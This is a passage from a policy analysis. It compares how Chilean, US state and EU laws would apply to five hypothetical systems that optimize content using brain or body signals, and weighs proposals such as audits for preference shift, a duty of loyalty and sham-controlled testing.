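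The UN Secretary-General's report A/81/351, presented to the General Assembly in October 2026, is mainly about courts, police and prisons. According to Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), the main concern is that governments could obtain recordings from gaming or wellness headsets and use them as evidence, treating brain signals as direct signs of what a person thinks or intends. The report calls for bans on coercive and abusive uses, and for informed consent, scientific validation and independent oversight. A ban on abusive uses could in principle cover commercial manipulation, but the report was written for justice systems, and its recommendations to states are not binding.

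## Whether the laws reach the optimization: five systems tested

The laws described so far use different definitions and remedies, so the easiest way to compare them is to apply them all to the same products. Five hypothetical systems cover the main uses of brain and body signals:

- **EEG feed:** a video app picks clips to raise the excitement it decodes from its users' EEG headphones.
- **Pulse feed:** the app has the same objective but measures excitement from heart rate and pupil size.
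- **Emotion app:** a chat app estimates how its users feel from their typing, voice and face, and learns which replies produce the strongest feelings.
- **Brain-model ads:** an advertiser revises its advertisements until an encoding model predicts a strong brain response, then shows the same advertisements to everyone. The viewers wear no sensor.
- **Pooled model:** a company removes the names from many people's EEG recordings and trains a general-purpose model on them before deciding what to use it for.

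The table treats each company as large enough to fall under every law and its users as adults at home. It also treats Delaware's amendments and Chile's new data statute as already in force, although they are due to start in January and October 2027, respectively.

| System | Chile | California | Connecticut | Delaware | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG feed | Yes: consent or another legal basis; perhaps no entertainment use at all (uncertain) | Yes, as neural data: notice and a right to limit some uses | Yes, as neural data: consent, necessity and a risk assessment | Yes, as neural data: consent, necessity and proportionality | Yes: legal basis, stated purpose and notice of emotion recognition |
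| Pulse feed | Yes, as personal data; stricter duties uncertain | Yes, as personal data; status as neural data uncertain | Yes, as personal data; status as health data uncertain | Yes, as personal data; status as sensitive data uncertain | Yes: same duties as the EEG feed |
| Emotion app | Yes, as personal data; stricter duties uncertain | Yes, as personal data, but not as neural data | Yes, as personal data; status as biometric or health data uncertain | Yes, as personal data; sensitive if it reveals a listed category | Yes: same duties for voice, face and typing rhythm, fewer for the meaning of words |
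| Brain-model ads | Not under data law; mental integrity uncertain | No | No | No | Yes under consumer law; AI Act uncertain |
| Pooled model | Consent to research uncertain | No, if truly de-identified | No, if truly de-identified | No, if truly de-identified | No, if truly anonymous |
| Does any duty limit the objective? | Uncertain, through mental integrity | No | Not for adults; partly for minors | No | Yes, if the system distorts decisions or a very large platform creates serious risks to wellbeing |

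The three state columns cover only privacy law. General bans on unfair or deceptive business practices could apply to any of these products, but officials would have to show deception or harm.

### The hardest cases

Chile could have the strictest rule for the EEG feed if its new data agency puts EEG in a category that companies cannot use for entertainment even with consent. The app would then have no brain signal to maximize. But because the rule would depend on the kind of data, it would stop a feed that calmed people as well as one that agitated them, and the company could switch to voice or typing data.

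How Connecticut law treats the pulse feed may depend on what the company calls its score. Pulse is not neural data there, but the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Broadband Internet, Gaming, Social Media, Online Services* (2025) also protects data that a company uses to identify someone's physical or mental health "condition, diagnosis or status". A watch that reports "high stress" arguably identifies a mental health status. The same reading labeled "high excitement" looks more like a fact about taste, so the company may not need consent.

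Even when Connecticut requires consent, the added necessity test may achieve little. Kim (2025), in *The Connecticut Data Privacy Act Gets an Overhaul (Again)*, calls the change "trivial at best and circular at worst", because the company chooses the purpose. The act also lets companies use data for internal operations that match what customers reasonably expect. A company that runs a feed could argue that retraining it on users' reactions qualifies.

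European law requires the emotion app to tell users that it recognizes emotions only if it infers them from biometric data. The Commission's guidelines treat the rhythm of someone's typing as biometric data, but not the meaning of their words. The app therefore has this duty if it infers sadness from slow, uneven keystrokes, but not if it infers sadness from the message "I feel awful". Data protection law and the ban on harmful manipulation still apply in the second case.

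It is unclear whether the AI Act's manipulation ban covers ads optimized on a brain model. The ban applies to AI systems that deploy manipulative techniques, and an advertiser could argue that its AI only drafted the ad and a person chose to publish it. A regulator could reply that the advertiser used the AI to produce the manipulation. In either case, the ban's tests for distorted decisions and significant harm would apply. Consumer law is easier to apply because it requires neither AI nor significant harm. It still requires a likely effect on people's decisions, which nobody has yet shown for content optimized on a brain model.

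The pooled model falls outside most of these laws if removing names makes the recordings anonymous. Connecticut's statute excludes de-identified data from personal data, and so does Delaware's in FindLaw's copy, which predates the 2026 amendments. In Chile, the Emotiv ruling might still require consent, unless the company could describe the training as product development. EU data protection authorities said in a December 2024 opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, because someone may be able to extract the data from it. The company also needs a legal basis for the recordings it holds before it removes the names.

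If the company later adapts the pooled model to headphone users and rewards it for exciting them, all the protections listed for the EEG feed apply to those users, but not to the people whose recordings were used to build the model, because their data no longer counts as personal by then.

### The stricter rule for minors

Of the three states in the table, Connecticut most clearly limits what a system may be optimized for, although the limit has nothing to do with neural data. A company that knows, or willfully disregards, that an online service has users under 18 may not use "any system design feature to significantly increase, sustain or extend" their use of it. Until July 2026, the law allowed such features with consent.

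The rule applies whether a feed learns from EEG, pulse or clicks, and it would also cover videos that the service had optimized on a brain model to keep minors watching. The rule would not stop a feed from making teenagers more excitable if they spent no more time on it. It also would not cover ads optimized on a brain model that sell more products without lengthening visits, though the act separately bans using minors' personal data for targeted advertising.

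Companies with underage users must also take reasonable care to avoid a "heightened risk of harm". The act's list of harms includes financial, physical and reputational injury, harassment and intrusions on privacy, but does not mention a lasting change in mood. The rule on design features exempts services that schools use and direct, which could include an app for classroom EEG headbands.

Delaware will also require companies to get teenagers' consent for profiling, as well as for targeted advertising and the sale of their data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The company running the EEG feed could therefore have to ask teenagers before learning what excites them, but the requirement would not restrict what the feed does once they agree.

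### Is neural data the right category?

The EEG feed and the pulse feed have the same objective and could affect users in the same way, but only the EEG feed clearly requires consent in Connecticut. Critics see this as the main weakness of neural-data laws.

In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind*, Solove (2026) argues that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient. Some definitions leave out the peripheral nervous system, and even a wider definition would not cover what companies can learn about mental activity from non-neural data. He concludes that the regulation of personal data in general needs rethinking.

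His companion essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), explains why adding more categories of sensitive data may not help. The retailer Target inferred that customers were pregnant from purchases such as unscented lotion and cotton balls, which no law would list as sensitive. Solove cites an overview of 327 studies that inferred attributes including health, politics and religion from other data. In one study, Facebook likes identified people's political party correctly 85% of the time. If ordinary data can reveal almost anything, lawmakers must either treat nearly all data as sensitive or leave gaps.

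These examples concern lasting traits, which a model can estimate from months of behavior. A sensor may help more with detecting whether a particular clip excites someone. The argument therefore shows that a ban on brain data would not keep people's minds private, but it does not show that a feed without sensors could match the EEG feed.

Magee and colleagues argue that current laws are both too specific and too narrow, and want to protect all "cognitive biometrics", including heart rate and eye movements. They reviewed the privacy policies of 17 makers of brain-computer interfaces, virtual reality headsets and fitness wearables. Two, Samsung and the fitness company WHOOP, indicated they might use biometric data for marketing. Others promised not to sell personal data, but under California law a company can keep that promise and still use the data in-house to target advertisements.

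Brain scientists have also questioned the law's focus on the brain. In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, Cohen and Halassa (2026) argue that everyday wearables can often read the mind better through the body. If they are right, companies may prefer the pulse feed for purely technical reasons, and laws that cover only the central nervous system will matter less as the products improve.

The wider category would give the pulse feed and much of the emotion app the same protection as the EEG feed. Magee and colleagues would also apply stricter rules to de-identified data, which would cover the pooled model. But brain-model ads would not be covered, because the advertiser has no data about the viewer. And a consent rule for the wider category would not limit what a system does after people agree.

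The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026) proposes organizing the law by use instead. Its author, José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief supporting Girardi against Emotiv, argues that rules based on use would protect data subjects without hindering basic research. A neuroscientist who studies vision and a company that tunes a feed may record identical signals, so a law based on data type treats them alike unless it adds an exemption. Victory similarly advises lawmakers to specify which uses or outcomes concern them. He warns that singling out neural data encourages exaggerated claims about mind reading and the belief that the brain is unlike every other source of personal information.

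A rule about use would help only if it described the use precisely. Sleep earbuds and the EEG feed both "personalize content using brain signals". To separate them, a law would have to distinguish systems by which state they promote and who chose that state. Few existing rules use either criterion.

One advantage of narrow definitions is that companies and regulators can check whether a device records EEG more easily than whether data could reveal a thought. But consumers may gain little from this clarity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), consumer contracts rarely use the term "neural data", and jurisdictions differ on whether the law covers smartwatches, earbuds and muscle-sensing wristbands.

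### Consent from a person who is changing

Most of the duties in the table depend on consent. Connecticut's law defines consent as a clear act of "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" agreement, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Legislature Amends Its Privacy Statute*. Informed consent is hard to give for a learning system, because neither the users nor the company knows what the system will discover about them. Solove similarly argues that people agree to share the data a notice describes, and the company then infers things the notice did not mention.

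A system that changes people creates a further problem. In the earlier ten-step example, the app could show calm or provoking clips, and the user's own ratings stayed the same. Suppose instead that the user always rates calm clips 1 but gets used to provoking ones, rating the first 0.2 and each later one 0.2 higher than the last.

| Ten clips | By the user's original ratings | By the user's ratings at the time |
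|---|---|---|
| Calm | 10 × 1 = 10 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Provoking | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 0.2 + 0.4 + … + 2.0 = 11 |

Before the first clip, the user would refuse the provoking feed. After six provoking clips, they rate the latest one 1.2 and would agree to continue. Both answers are sincere, but the app produced the second one. Asking for consent repeatedly does not solve this, because a system that changes what people like can also change whether they agree.

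Current renewal rules also don't focus on the people most affected. Colorado requires a company to ask for consent again when someone has not interacted with it for 24 months, so a person who watches every evening may never receive another request. The right to withdraw consent has a similar weakness, since someone who has come to enjoy the feed won't want to withdraw. If they do leave, some of the feed's effects may remain, just as people in the experiment on X kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm.

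Later preferences may count as well as the original ones. Someone might slowly come to love opera and be glad of it, even though they would have refused that change at first. A law could require that people be asked, before they start using the app and again after a few weeks without it, what kinds of change they would welcome. Their answers could still conflict, and someone would have to decide which one counts.

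Consent to train the pooled model is also difficult because people cannot give specific consent to uses that nobody has chosen yet, and some of the recordings come from clinical studies decades ago. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers hide short stretches of a recording and train the model to fill them in from what came before and after. This training involves no particular task, and developers can later adapt the model with very little labeled data. One such model needed only five examples to learn to detect early-stage Alzheimer's disease. The paper suggests moving from individual ownership toward stewardship and collective governance.

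People may also have to consent to the use of their neural data to get something they need. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) warns that treating neural data as property could make it normal for people to trade it for a job, insurance or access to a service. The answer may be to ban some uses even when people consent. The US MIND Act contemplates such bans, according to Cooley's *The MIND Act* (2025), but gives no examples of uses to ban.

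### What data rules can still do

Data rules can weaken a closed loop even if they don't mention its objective. A system rewarded for an EEG reading cannot learn from someone who refuses to provide one. In the earlier calculation, an app choosing among 100 clips picked one worth 2.05 on average when it used both clicks and a decoder, and 1.77 when it used clicks alone. If the app were selecting for excitement instead of value, withdrawing the sensor data would usefully reduce its effect, but only by about a seventh.

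Deletion could have a larger effect on personalized systems. A decoder trained for months on one person's brain signals would need retraining from scratch if the company deleted both the recordings and the settings learned from them. A law that covered only the recordings would leave the trained decoder intact.

Purpose limits could stop a company from quietly turning a sleep headband into an entertainment sensor. Connecticut now requires consent for a "material new purpose". Kim lists the factors that decide whether a purpose qualifies, including what people reasonably expected, how the new purpose relates to the old one, and how the change might affect people. The last factor lets a regulator consider the effect on the person as well as the flow of data. But a company can avoid the test by announcing the entertainment purpose at the start.

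In Connecticut and Delaware, the right to see one's own data also covers inferences, so users of the pulse feed could ask for its estimates of their excitement. Connecticut makes an exception when disclosure would reveal a trade secret. Researchers could collect the estimates from many users and check whether they predict which clips appear next, though the estimates themselves would not show what the feed maximizes.

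These protections have the advantage of already being law in many countries. Tech Policy Press' *Neurodata, the New Epicenter of Data Protection* predicts that many existing data-protection requirements will apply to consumer neurotechnology, but leaves open whether they are sufficient. At a panel described in Digital Watch Observatory's *Main Topic 2*, Damien Eke argued that existing rules such as the GDPR do not explicitly address neural data. He also warned of "ethics dumping", in which questionable research moves to places with weaker oversight. The legal researcher Petra Zandonella countered that European privacy rights are already broad enough and that a new right to mental privacy could create legal uncertainty.

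Refusing to share data is least effective against systems that need data from only a few people. Meta trained its encoding model, TRIBE v2, on recordings from only 25 volunteers, so millions of viewers could refuse to be scanned without weakening ads optimized using brain models.

### Objections to regulating objectives

The first problem with a rule on objectives would be proving what a system is optimizing. The EEG feed's reward may appear in its code as "decoded excitement", but a company could get much the same behavior by rewarding viewing time and giving the system the EEG as context. If excited people watch longer, the system will learn to excite them, even if its engineers never intended this. An inspector would therefore have to test what the system does as well as read its code.

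Rules on objectives can also be paternalistic. People pay to be frightened by horror films, and some would buy an app that excited them as much as possible. A law that banned such an app would replace their judgment with the state's. An exception for goals that users choose would answer part of the objection, but a system can influence which goals people choose, as the example with changing ratings shows.

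The US Constitution's protection of free speech is another obstacle. Yaeger (2026), who proposes ways to strengthen Minnesota's approach, lists constitutional barriers among the fundamental challenges to regulating neural privacy. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale and use of doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing because it singled out marketers and what they wanted to say. A ban on using brain data for advertising could face the same objection, while a consent rule covering nearly all uses would be easier to defend.

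Courts have not settled how free-speech protection applies to a feed based only on users' reactions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a platform expresses itself when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority expressly did not decide whether this holds for feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online. The EEG feed resembles those because it selects clips only for raising a reading. Its owner could strengthen a free-speech defense by adding editorial standards.

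A state may regulate a feed that counts as speech if it has good enough reasons. But in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state's studies did not prove that the games caused harm. A state would have a similar problem with the EEG feed today, because none of the experiments on existing feeds tested a feed rewarded for a brain signal.

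Rules about how a system selects content may fare better in court than rules about the content itself. In September 2025, a federal appeals court declined to block most of a California law that requires parental consent before minors receive feeds personalized with their data. A rule against rewarding a system for exciting its viewers could similarly apply to every clip, whatever its message. Courts would probably be stricter with a rule against showing "content that makes people angry," because it would depend on what the content said.

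### Four proposals

Lawmakers could regulate objectives directly, or require companies to test and justify their effects. Four proposals would cover different parts of the problem.

| Proposal | What it would catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban affect as a reward | EEG feed, pulse feed and emotion app, if their estimates enter the reward | Systems that use the signal only as context; brain-model ads, unless the ban covers predicted responses; the pooled model |
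| Audit for induced preference shift | Lasting changes from the EEG feed, pulse feed or emotion app | Brief moods, effects on small groups, most single advertisements; the pooled model until someone deploys it |
| Impose a duty of loyalty | Harm to users of the EEG feed, pulse feed or emotion app; misuse of customers' recordings in the pooled model | Brain-model ads shown to people who have no relationship with the advertiser |
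| Require sham-controlled tests | Whether the signal makes the EEG feed, pulse feed or emotion app more powerful | Harm that would occur without the signal; the pooled model until someone deploys it |

**Banning affect as a reward** would be the most direct approach and the easiest to write badly. A ban on using any estimate of feeling in the reward would also prevent developers from penalizing an app for distressing its user. It would affect earbuds whose reward is based on relaxing someone who bought them to relax. A narrower rule could prohibit a company from increasing a user's arousal unless the user had asked for that effect and could set a limit. But the company could still use viewing time as the reward. If the scores in the original ten-step example were minutes watched instead of measured excitement, the app would choose provoking clips for the same reason.

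**Audits for induced preference shift** avoid this loophole because they measure the system's effect on people. An auditor could recruit new users, whose tastes the feed has not already changed, and randomly assign them to the ordinary feed or a comparison feed. Both groups would be asked about their tastes before, during and after a trial of several months.

The size of the audit would depend on the effect it needed to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

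*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people. A shift of 0.2 requires about 390 people per group, and a shift of 0.05 requires about 6,300. If a feed shifted only 2% of its users, each by a full standard deviation, the average would move by 0.02 and each group would need about 39,000 people. A large platform could run such a test, but a start-up selling EEG headphones could not. An auditor who suspected that a small group was vulnerable would do better to recruit that group directly.

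Auditors of brain-model ads could compare the effects of repeated exposure to a campaign with those of ordinary advertisements, since a single advertisement would probably change tastes too little to measure. An audit also needs a standard for which changes are acceptable, and access to the company's systems and records. An opinion article in MedCity News calls for neurotechnology to have audit trails and clear safety limits, and compares the tests and logs it wants for brain stimulation with those that govern aviation and pharmaceuticals. Logs of what a feed showed and what reward it received would let auditors study harm that a short trial missed.

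**A duty of loyalty** would require a company to act in the interests of people who trust it with their data, as a lawyer must act for a client. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog proposed such a duty for privacy law in 2021. It would apply whether the data came from EEG or typing, and a person's consent to a broad notice would not permit the company to exploit them. Other scholars, including Lina Khan and David Pozen, have objected to a similar idea because company directors already owe duties to shareholders, whose profits may depend on capturing users' attention.

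Under the duty, courts would also have to decide whether a user's interests are those they had at the start or those they have now. This may not matter in clear cases, such as an app that learns to agitate people who keep saying they want to relax. Viewers of brain-model ads would need protection from consumer law instead, because they have not entrusted the advertiser with anything.

**Sham-controlled testing** would compare a system that receives a user's real readings with an identical one that receives someone else's. It could strengthen the necessity tests in Connecticut and Delaware. If users enjoyed a feed just as much when it used someone else's EEG, the company would struggle to claim that it needed their EEG to make the feed enjoyable. Testers could check the emotion app the same way, by giving it estimates from another person's face and voice. Brain-model ads have no reading to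 replace, so testers could instead compare them with ads optimized on ordinary video features.

A product could pass the test and still be unsafe. If real readings made the EEG feed better at exciting people, the test would confirm that the sensor worked and that the feed might need closer supervision. The testers would have to record whether users were glad of the effect, including some weeks after they stopped using the feed.

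None of these proposals would limit what a pooled model may do before somebody builds a product with it. The developer's licence could forbid customers from optimizing people's feelings unless those people ask for it. Meta's licence for TRIBE v2 already prohibits commercial use, but such terms bind only those who accept them, and only the licensor has much reason to enforce them.
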